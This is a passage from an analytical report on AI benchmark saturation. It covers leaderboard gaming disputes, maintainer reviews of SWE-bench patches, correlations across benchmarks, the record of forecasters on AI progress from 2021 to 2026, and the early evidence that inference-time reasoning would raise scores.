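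LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, and that any company could test private versions. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had reported a much larger gain from a simulation, and LMArena objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was chosen arbitrarily. The paper is inconsistent about the result, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

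New votes remove the luck, as LMArena says, but not the effect of choosing among versions that really differ, because the winner will be the one that best suits Arena voters. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097 even though they had done about equally well on internal tests. Willison, the programmer who had welcomed SWE-bench's independent leaderboard, complained that LMArena's reply had skipped the main point, that private testing with selective publication encourages companies to game the ranking.

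Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena in April 2025, and users couldn't understand why. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may be because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users had. By September 2025, LMArena's policy was to list only generally available models.

LMArena also objected that the training experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of live votes. This does limit what the experiment shows about the Arena, but it matters less for hard benchmarks, which are also fixed sets of questions.

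### Obscure and newly written tests

If developers train mainly for famous tests, their models should do worse on an obscure test of the same skill. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham proposed finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it follows the general trend. He saw two difficulties. Outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on. Tests on which leading models do badly also tend to attract attention, so the unusual tests that people hear about are not a fair sample.

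His own improvised test has this problem. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI researchers laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the instructions each part first appeared. The top models scored around 40%, while people could apparently do the task in well under half an hour. No company is likely to have trained for it, but models are generally weaker with images than with text, so the low score doesn't show that their text scores come from training aimed at benchmarks. WeirdML V2, the unusual machine-learning test that showed no acceleration in 2024, is stronger evidence, though it covers only one area.

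Newly written tests avoid the problem of familiarity, but they allow a fair comparison with old ones only if they are similarly hard. ProgramBench's launch score of 0% doesn't show that SWE-bench scores were inflated, because rebuilding a whole program is much harder than fixing a bug. SWE-bench Multimodal, a related set of tasks with images, offers a fairer comparison. Brand and Denain note that its makers found a model did better on bug reports written after its training ended than on earlier ones. The sample was small and the newer tasks may have been easier, but if the model had relied on familiar problems, it should have done worse on the newer reports.

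MirrorCode, released in June 2026, gives a rough check on how far coding ability extends beyond small repairs. Some of the programs in the benchmark run to tens of thousands of lines, and Epoch AI reported two weeks after the release that the best model had scored 56%. A model that had only learned to make five-line fixes in Django could not have done that, so the result shows that coding ability had become broad. It doesn't show whether that ability grew out of practice on SWE-bench, because companies were by then also training on longer tasks.

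### Patches that maintainers would reject

In March 2026 METR compared SWE-bench scores with project maintainers' decisions on whether to accept a change, a standard closer to real work. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Those three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing the source of each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For its main analysis, METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted all the others as rejected.

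Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a 34% approval rate, for example, would become an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the benchmark's, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Using estimates of how long each task takes a person, METR calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These times are rough because nearly all the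 tasks are short.

The gap was 18 points for the machine-learning library scikit-learn and 43 for the testing tool pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so some of the difference may be due to that person's strictness. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR doesn't claim that models can't pass review, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. It asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

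The size of the gap is not evidence of targeting by itself, because automated tests check only whether code works in certain cases, and a patch can pass them and still be unacceptable even if nobody has trained for the benchmark. Targeting should make the gap grow, because models would improve faster at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers. METR found that scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark's, but the standard error is 5.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passing patches for about 30 of the 95 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had them for 63 some 15 months later, a gain of about 28 percentage points a year. Taken at face value, METR's estimate means that about a third of the gain in test scores didn't carry over to maintainers' decisions.

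That third is a weak estimate. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12, and in scikit-learn it reversed. The reasons for rejection also changed in a way you wouldn't expect from targeting. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure. Anthropic must have improved code quality by some means other than training on whether tests pass.

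METR had earlier evidence of a gap between scores and usefulness. In an experiment, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used the AI tools of early 2025, when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the Verified tasks. METR thinks its later results make the slowdown a little less surprising. The newest model in the study of patches dates from September 2025, so the results may not hold for the models of 2026.

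### Scores that rise together

Scores on most benchmarks rise together. If companies were raising scores on a few famous tests without making their models more capable, scores on the others would stay flat. For each pair of well-covered benchmarks, Epoch AI ranked the models on both and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The median was 0.73. Benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, agreed only slightly better (0.79) than benchmarks in different categories (0.68). In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared eight benchmarks and found positive correlations between all 28 pairs.

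Burnham analyzed these correlations with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. One sum accounted for about half of the variation in the data. Its weights were similar for famous and lesser-known tests, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.26 for WeirdML and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. If labs' heavy training for launch tables had distorted scores on the famous tests, those scores should have followed a separate pattern.

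The next pattern was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that fitted it were good at carrying out tasks with tools and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five that fitted it best were all Anthropic's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so in this case a company's priorities seem to have affected the scores. Of two earlier studies by other researchers, one found a single underlying ability in such data and the other found three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to changes in the set of models and to overly narrow collections of benchmarks.

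These correlations are weaker evidence of a single general ability than they seem. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores on any two tests will correlate strongly if they include models from both years. Suppose a company trained its models separately in chemistry and in chess, and they improved at both every year. The models would rank in the same order on a chemistry test and a chess test, even though training in one had not improved the other.

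Burnham therefore distinguishes two possible worlds that produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on everything, so a developer who raises it improves every score. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, which they do because customers want all of them. He thinks Anthropic's distinctive profile and the spending on specialised training tasks are some evidence for the contingent world, but he doesn't consider the matter settled.

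The correlations between scores on different benchmarks limit how much targeting of individual benchmarks can explain. A company could have inflated its SWE-bench score by several points that way, but it could not have produced most of the rise from 2% to 80% while its models improved on so many other tests. The correlations don't rule out training aimed at nearly every kind of checkable task. For a benchmark maker, that kind of training has much the same effect as general improvement, because scores on a new test go up either way. The exception is a test unlike anything developers have trained on, which would stay difficult for much longer if progress came from such training than if it came from general improvement.

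### Whether fame shortens a test's life

When a benchmark becomes famous, developers have a reason to train for it, so its success could make it saturate sooner. SWE-bench fits this account well. Yang said the format had been "meaningful for two years", and during that time people submitted hundreds of leaderboard entries, built scaffolds around it and produced a large supply of similar training tasks. A 2023 forecast of its lifespan based on the general pace of progress would have left out all of that effort.

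But the other benchmarks don't show that fame matters most. GPQA appeared in many launch announcements, yet Epoch AI said it had "remarkable staying power". Humanity's Last Exam received a great deal of attention, but its scores rose by 2.2 logits a year, more slowly than those of the other tests compared earlier. All of those tests were well known, so the comparison has no obscure hard benchmark as a control. Fame may also result from progress, since people lose interest in a test on which no model improves.

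How easily developers can make more tasks of the same kind may matter more. Any Python project with good tests can supply tasks like SWE-bench's, and people can invent coloured-grid puzzles like ARC-AGI-2's without special knowledge. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 6.9 logits a year. New questions for GPQA need experts to write and check them, and practising on some obscure facts doesn't teach a model the others that Humanity's Last Exam tests. FrontierMath's fourth tier is an exception, because its problems are very expensive to write, yet its scores rose by 5.5 logits a year. Mathematics tasks in general are cheap to produce, according to Barber and Denain, and training on easier problems may have been enough. One seller told them, however, that practice on mathematics transfers less well to other abilities.

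Some benchmark makers want developers to train for their tests. Yang described a benchmark as something that models can't quite do yet and that its maker wants to help them do. Such a maker should expect the test to become too easy sooner if more people use it.

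## How forecasters did on the same benchmarks

A team that publishes a benchmark has some reason to present it as hard, because few people want a test that models will soon pass. Outside forecasters, who predict scores for small prizes or to build a good record, don't have that motive. If the makers misjudged the pace mainly because they were promoting their work, outside forecasters should have done much better.

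### Steinhardt's contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems that his group had released. Models improved on it much faster than the forecasters predicted, as Steinhardt reported in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

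Between 60 and 70 people on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, gave a probability distribution for the best score on each benchmark on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best MATH score at the start was 6.9%, and their central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, close to the 52% they had forecast for 2025. On MMLU, they forecast 57.1% for June 2022, and the actual score was 67.5%. Both actual scores fell outside the range the forecasters had considered 90% likely. Their forecasts were much closer on a video-recognition test, and they slightly overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

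The MATH result depended heavily on timing. The record came from Minerva, a model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, and Google published it on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high.

The forecasters accounted for the S-curve. Their figures for the four years were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, a fairly steady gain of about 0.7 logits a year. They had the shape about right, but the actual score rose by 2.6 logits in the first year alone.

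The low prizes and the website's restrictions probably don't fully explain the forecasters' error. The prize pool came to about $20 per person per question, and the website limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, around $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit, and it gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% even by 2026.

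When Steinhardt first saw the Hypermind forecasts, he thought they were too bold. He had expected MATH to stay hard for some time, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. One of MATH's makers therefore expected slower progress than the paid outside forecasters did, and even they greatly underestimated it.

Forecasts were much better calibrated by June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. This time Steinhardt had published his own forecasts, and the results fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH but missed again on MMLU, for which their median forecast the previous summer had been 72.5%.

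Steinhardt's group had spent an hour listing possible improvements to models and guessing how many points each would add. Most of them happened, but he missed some, including the extra training data that usually comes with a larger model. But 2023 was also easier to forecast, because the best MATH score rose by only 0.8 logits, less than a third of the previous year's gain. Two results are too few to show that anyone had learned to anticipate a jump like Minerva's.

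The rules also affected the official result. The MATH question excluded models that could run programs, because a short script can solve many competition problems by trying every case. Soon after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code tool, nearly 15 points above the official result.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity. The 169 participants were domain experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of past predictions. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025, and both groups had underestimated AI progress.

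The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

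Some participants knew about the earlier mistake, and one cited Steinhardt's first results during the tournament as a warning not to underestimate progress. The groups still underestimated it, although the AI experts on average gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

Participants in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and experts' was $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

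### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey of AI forecasts for 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 during that period, so many of them knew its scores when they answered.

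The table lists the five benchmark questions as Epoch AI reported them in its analysis of the results. RE-Bench scores are on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests whether a model can do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | After o3's announcement | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
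|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | no new score | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no new score | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022, and the respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. On each benchmark, around 130 to 150 people gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share whose range did contain it was between 70% (on Cybench) and 87% (on SWE-bench Verified).

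The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because the median combines two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before o3's announcement was about 30 points too low, which puts it near 10%, and that the median made afterwards was about 10 points too high. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that, by the end of 2024, o3 had already beaten the earlier group's forecast for the end of 2025.

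OSWorld's starting score and its result come from rather different tests, because a major update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks and about a tenth of them rely on live data from the web. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher, which would make the forecast an underestimate.

### Why the respondents missed

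A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, where the forecasts were furthest off, Epoch AI found that many had not extrapolated the existing trend and had just said that the benchmark looked hard. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Neither explanation depends on a mistaken view of what the models could learn.

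Forecasters disagreed about OSWorld because they disagreed about what made it difficult. Some thought developers would overcome the obstacles with ordinary engineering, so they forecast high scores. Others thought models would struggle because the tasks involve reading a screen. It later emerged that a model can do much of OSWorld by typing commands, without looking at the screen. The cautious forecasters had judged the tasks by how a person would do them, much as benchmark makers do when they measure difficulty in expert hours.

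SWE-bench Verified was the one benchmark where the median forecast was clearly too high. Respondents argued that coding tasks suit reasoning models, that companies work hard to raise this score, and that scores rise quickly in the middle of the S-curve. Epoch AI's analyst agreed with all three arguments and was puzzled that the score hadn't reached 90%. He doubted that faulty tasks were the reason, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks.

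OpenAI's audit of February 2026 weakens that reply. It found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks, which would limit an honest solver to about 83.6%. Models had passed some of the faulty tasks by using details they remembered from training, so the 87% probably includes tasks no model could have solved fairly. A forecast of 88% was too high for the benchmark, but it may have been about right for the models.

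The analyst made the same kind of mistake on FrontierMath. In May 2025 he expected the best score to pass 50% easily by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. He reasoned that if a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, a model that could do most graduate work should solve nearly all of those. He now thinks the tiers don't neatly separate what models can and can't solve, and that he read too much into o3's jump to 24%. That score came from OpenAI's own test, and the highest Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%. Wrong answer keys, which Epoch AI had not yet discovered, must also have held scores down.

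### Forecasting sites on two of the hardest tests

On 18 March 2025, two months after Humanity's Last Exam came out, Metaculus asked its forecasters to predict the highest score that any AI would reach on the full exam before 2026. After 14 people had forecast, the median was 64.6%, with a 75% chance of a score above 50.6%. After 24 people had forecast, the estimate was 55.4%.

Both figures were too high. The best score by the end of the year was 41.0% without tools and 50.0% with them. The exam's makers, who had called a score above 50% "plausible", came closer than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the forecasters had seen at least two more months of progress. With so few forecasters, a handful of new ones can move the median a lot, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

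FrontierMath's score at the end of 2025 attracted more attention, and predictions of it swung widely. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the prices serve as probabilities. In a version of the market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* that closed in February 2025, traders gave a 59% chance to a score of 50% or more. By October, Manifold traders gave a 57% chance to a score of 35% or less. The actual score was 40.7%, in a range that traders had given a 12% chance in February and a 9% chance in October.

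In February the traders had just seen o3's jump in score. By October the best score had stayed around 30% for months, and they expected little change in the remaining weeks, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. On Metaculus, 22 forecasters answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* Their estimate was 42.4%, very close to the actual result.

### Forecasts for 2026

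For 2026, the AI Digest survey included FrontierMath's Tier 4, and Manifold ran a matching market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* In February the market's median forecast was about 64%, with a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more. By May the median had risen to about 68%, and the chance of 90% or more was still 4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September.

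Part of this gap comes from errors in the benchmark. Before Epoch AI corrected Tier 4 in June, a model that solved only the sound problems would have scored 62%, almost exactly what the traders expected. So they may have been roughly right about the score on the uncorrected test, but wrong about how much of the remaining difficulty came from flawed problems. Under the market's rules, it would switch to an updated version of similar difficulty, so a careful trader could have allowed for a correction.

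The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, who have forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports low median forecasts, although the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2030 forecasts are still open, but the panel was again slow to anticipate progress, even after the institute had published how badly forecasters in its 2022 tournament had done on AI.

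### Before and after o3

The split in the FrontierMath forecasts is the most direct evidence that people underestimated progress because they didn't know about better reasoning models. Forecasts on the same survey question rose from about 10% in early December to about 50% in January, and the main thing that had changed was a single announcement. The comparison isn't perfect, since different people answered in each month.

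OpenAI announced o3 with new scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, which gave later respondents a much better starting point on those two benchmarks. It announced no new scores for Cybench or OSWorld, and the median forecasts for them were 20 and 13 points too low, respectively. Forecasters who took o3 as evidence about models in general should have raised those forecasts too, because both benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and reasoning training improves performance most on that kind of task. Perhaps many did raise them, but not by enough.

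The errors of 2021 and 2022 came before reasoning models existed, so those models can't have caused them. Minerva got its score through more mathematical training data, step-by-step answers and voting over many attempts. In both cases, a new method raised scores suddenly, and people who had made their forecasts before it appeared were far off.

Forecasters' errors got smaller, though not steadily. The median forecasts for 2022 missed by 38 points on MATH and 10 on MMLU, while the survey's misses for 2025 ranged from 1 to 20 points. After o3, the errors went in both directions. The Metaculus forecasters and the February traders overestimated progress in 2025, the October traders underestimated it for the last three months of that year, and the Tier 4 traders underestimated it for 2026. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario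 Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking people's calibration. The dozen or so benchmark questions that have resolved, many of which depended on the same few model releases, are too few to show that forecasters have solved the problem.

### Extrapolation against judgement

In the 2022 tournament, neither superforecasters nor experts individually beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of all participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend method.

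That result is weak evidence about AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A forecast of no change on MATH would have been badly wrong.

Continuing a trend is more promising, and Epoch AI cites the failure to do so as a reason for the Cybench miss. Humanity's Last Exam scores rose about 2 logits a year, so one crude rule is to add 2 logits to each starting score in the survey. This gives 80% for Cybench and 71% for OSWorld, much closer to the actual results of 82% and 72.6% than the respondents' median forecasts were. The rule does much worse than the medians on SWE-bench Verified, where it gives 95%, and on FrontierMath, where it gives 70%.

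Those are also the two tests where reviewers later found many faulty questions. If models could not get points from those questions, either at the start or at the end, the rule gives about 82% for SWE-bench Verified and 48% for FrontierMath. The actual scores were 80.9% and 40.7%. Nobody knew the pace or the number of faults in December 2024, so this calculation relies on hindsight. Still, it suggests that some of the overshooting came from bad answer keys and not from overestimating the models.

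The larger difficulty for a benchmark's maker is that a new test has no trend to extrapolate. The Hypermind forecasters had results from only a couple of models when they made their predictions for MATH. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking instead at how scores on older benchmarks had risen after publication, such as LAMBADA, a word-prediction test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The best score on MATH then rose almost identically, from 6.9% to 50.3%, and on Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 8.0% to 41.0% in ten months. Phan and colleagues had used this kind of comparison for their forecast. It can mislead, because people remember the benchmarks on which scores rose quickly and the pace varies a lot between tests, but a maker already has the necessary data on publication day.

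Forecasters did better when they broke the judgement into parts, as Steinhardt's group did in 2022, than when they went by how hard the questions looked. Some Cybench respondents gave the difficulty of the tasks as a reason, but every benchmark in the survey is hard.

### Whether expecting fast progress helped

The AI Digest respondents were an unusual group. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. They may have done well in 2025 simply because they expected fast progress and it happened that year.

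People in the survey who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. The group with later dates had a slightly better average score, 0.059 against −0.014 on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The test is limited because the survey had few real sceptics. About four in five people in the later group still expected these machines by 2040.

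In the 2022 tournament, which is a rougher comparison, the domain experts gave higher probabilities to AI progress than the superforecasters did, and they were closer to the actual results on all four questions. Neither group had seen ChatGPT, and the experts may have done better because they followed the research rather than because they were optimistic. Steinhardt, for instance, noted that the superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH were low because they had not accounted for Minerva's result.

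The AI Digest respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated it on Cybench and OSWorld. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. A simple bias towards expecting fast progress would have made them overestimate most things. The size of the group also helped, regardless of how optimistic its members were, because a median of several hundred forecasts cancels many individual mistakes. The Metaculus question on Humanity's Last Exam had 14 and then 24 forecasters, so it benefited much less from this effect.

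Doing well one year didn't guarantee doing well the next. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third among the 421 respondents. In January 2026 she published new predictions on her blog. By early March, her forecast of the length of software tasks that models could complete looked clearly too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

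## Which causes could be seen when each benchmark was designed

Forecasters with nothing to sell also underestimated progress, which makes it harder to blame the makers' errors on salesmanship. But whether a team could have avoided its errors depends on what it could have read while it was still writing questions. The publication date is a late cut-off for that evidence, because a large benchmark takes months to build and most of the choices come early.

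Benchmark makers could have worked out one cause in 2023 without new evidence. A question that current models fail may be only slightly too hard for them, and a score near zero can rise slowly and then quickly, as scores on MATH had already done by mid-2022. Evidence for the other causes appeared at times that can be roughly dated.

### Early signs that longer thinking would pay

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) gave a clear early measurement of how far a longer search can replace training. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, on Hex, where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero searches through possible moves before it plays, so either more training or a longer search can make it play better. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training let the program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth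 of the search. At that rate, 100 times more search has about the same effect as 50 times more training.

Jones had not expected this. The paper's explanation is that a search handles only one position, while training has to prepare the program for every position it might meet. But in Hex the program knows exactly what position follows each move, and the rules determine who won. A language model answering a physics question has no equivalent, so exam writers had little reason to apply the result to their own work.

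Language models provided more directly relevant evidence, some of which Timothy Lee describes in Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*. In late 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. It had one model write 100 answers to each problem and a second model, the verifier, pick the best. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a single model 30 times its size.

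In May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI took this further in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They hired people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and used the labels to train a model that estimates the chance that each step is right. Multiplying those chances gives a score for the whole solution. A version of GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the highest-scoring solution was right 78.2% of the time. This method beat a majority vote by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. It also scored higher, 72.9% to 61.3%, on recent school and competition exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

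Lightman and colleagues did not improve the model that wrote the solutions. They called reinforcement learning for that model "a natural next step" but deliberately left it out. Sixteen months later, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning.

Villalobos and Atkinson (July 2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated the rate at which training and inference compute can be traded for each other with several techniques, including Jones's game search, which they replicated. Their estimates for language models depend on the task.

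| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with several reasoning steps | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-3, and that on suitable tasks people could already imitate a model one generation ahead of any that existed by using more compute at inference. It expected companies to keep inference cheap in the products they sold while running much more capable versions of the same models at a smaller scale. It recommended that people who evaluate models use extra inference compute to anticipate what would later become widely available. I can't think of better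 advice for a benchmark maker in 2023, and Epoch AI launched its own benchmark, FrontierMath, 15 months later.

The last row of the table is easy to misread, though. It applies when the solver can check its own attempts, as when a programmer runs the tests. On GPQA or FrontierMath only the grader has the answers, so the first two rows are the relevant ones. The first row has held up fairly well. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond at a score of 70%. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach that score, while the larger ones needed 111,300. That is 14 times as many, within the predicted range. (The analysis itself gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match its own token counts but is also within the range.)

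*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023) notes that writers on AI forecasting had paid little attention to techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Epoch AI reports that some of these techniques improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have, at less than 1% of the cost.

### The rumours of November 2023

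On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired and rehired Sam Altman, reports appeared about a secret project at the company called Q\*. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) relied on two unnamed people. One said that a new model with "vast computing resources" could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, which had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify the claim or see the letter that staff had reportedly sent to the board. Hetzner (2023) repeated the story in Fortune the next morning.

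The reports came out a month after SWE-bench and in the same month as GPQA, too late to affect the design of either. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were published about a year later, so their makers had time to consider the reports.

On 24 November, Lambert (2023) argued in *The Q\* hypothesis* that the information needed to identify the project had been "right in front of us". He guessed that OpenAI had a model explore a tree of possible reasoning steps, scored each step with a model like Lightman's, and trained on the results by reinforcement learning. The vast computing resources would be used to have AI do the scoring instead of people. He called this a much smaller leap than the excitement suggested.

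Lee came to a similar view and noticed that OpenAI had hired Noam Brown, who had built a poker program that beat the best human players. Brown had written in June that a general form of this kind of search might make inference 1,000 times slower and more costly, but asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug.

But Lee doubted that a breakthrough was close. He thought OpenAI needed a way to check solutions automatically, and in May it had still been paying people to check them. He also thought a general reasoner would have to learn from its failed attempts as it worked, and that OpenAI or anyone else might take a while to build one that could.

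Both writers named most of the right parts, but neither expected a method as simple as the one DeepSeek published in 2025, which rewarded only the final answer and used no search tree or scores for individual steps. That removed Lee's first obstacle, since his article mentions that MATH came with answers that a program could check. The two guesses may have been closer to o1's method, which OpenAI has not fully published.

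Published results still made the idea look weak. *Math-Shepherd* (December 2023) describes a way to label reasoning steps automatically, using only whether solutions reached the correct final answer. Reinforcement learning with these labels raised a small open model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The MATH gain is 0.2 logits, or a little over a month of progress at the pace seen on Humanity's Last Exam. A benchmark maker who read the paper would have had no reason to expect o1, which came out nine months later.

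### What changed with o1

OpenAI confirmed the rumours by releasing o1, which anyone could test. On 12 September 2024, it published curves showing that scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, and said that the limits on scaling this method "differ substantially" from those on ordinary training. It also said that leading models did so well on MATH and GSM8K that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. FrontierMath came out eight weeks later.

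Epoch AI had noticed techniques like o1's, but said in its interviews with mathematicians that whether they would be enough "remains to be seen". ARC Prize was also undecided, asking "Will it scale up?" and wondering why a model so good at contests did only modestly on the ARC puzzles.

That was a fair reading of mixed evidence, because o1 had also failed almost all of FrontierMath. But o1's method had just produced a huge jump in AIME scores, and Epoch AI didn't know how much more progress it would bring. The sensible response was to allow for the benchmark lasting a short time as well as a long time.

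The teams that published in 2025 already knew that reasoning models worked, and had to judge only how fast they would improve.

### Tools, leaks, targeting and earlier tests

Evidence for the other causes is older and easier to find. In the summer of 2023, a code tool raised GPT-4's MATH score. This gave SWE-bench's makers a published example of how much running programs helps a model, a few months before they released results for models that couldn't run them.

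Contamination was a routine worry by then. Lightman and colleagues disclosed that they had moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into their training data, and they tested only on the remaining 500. They took their extra questions from exams released after GPT-4's training data was complete. The table below lists the precautions that later teams took.

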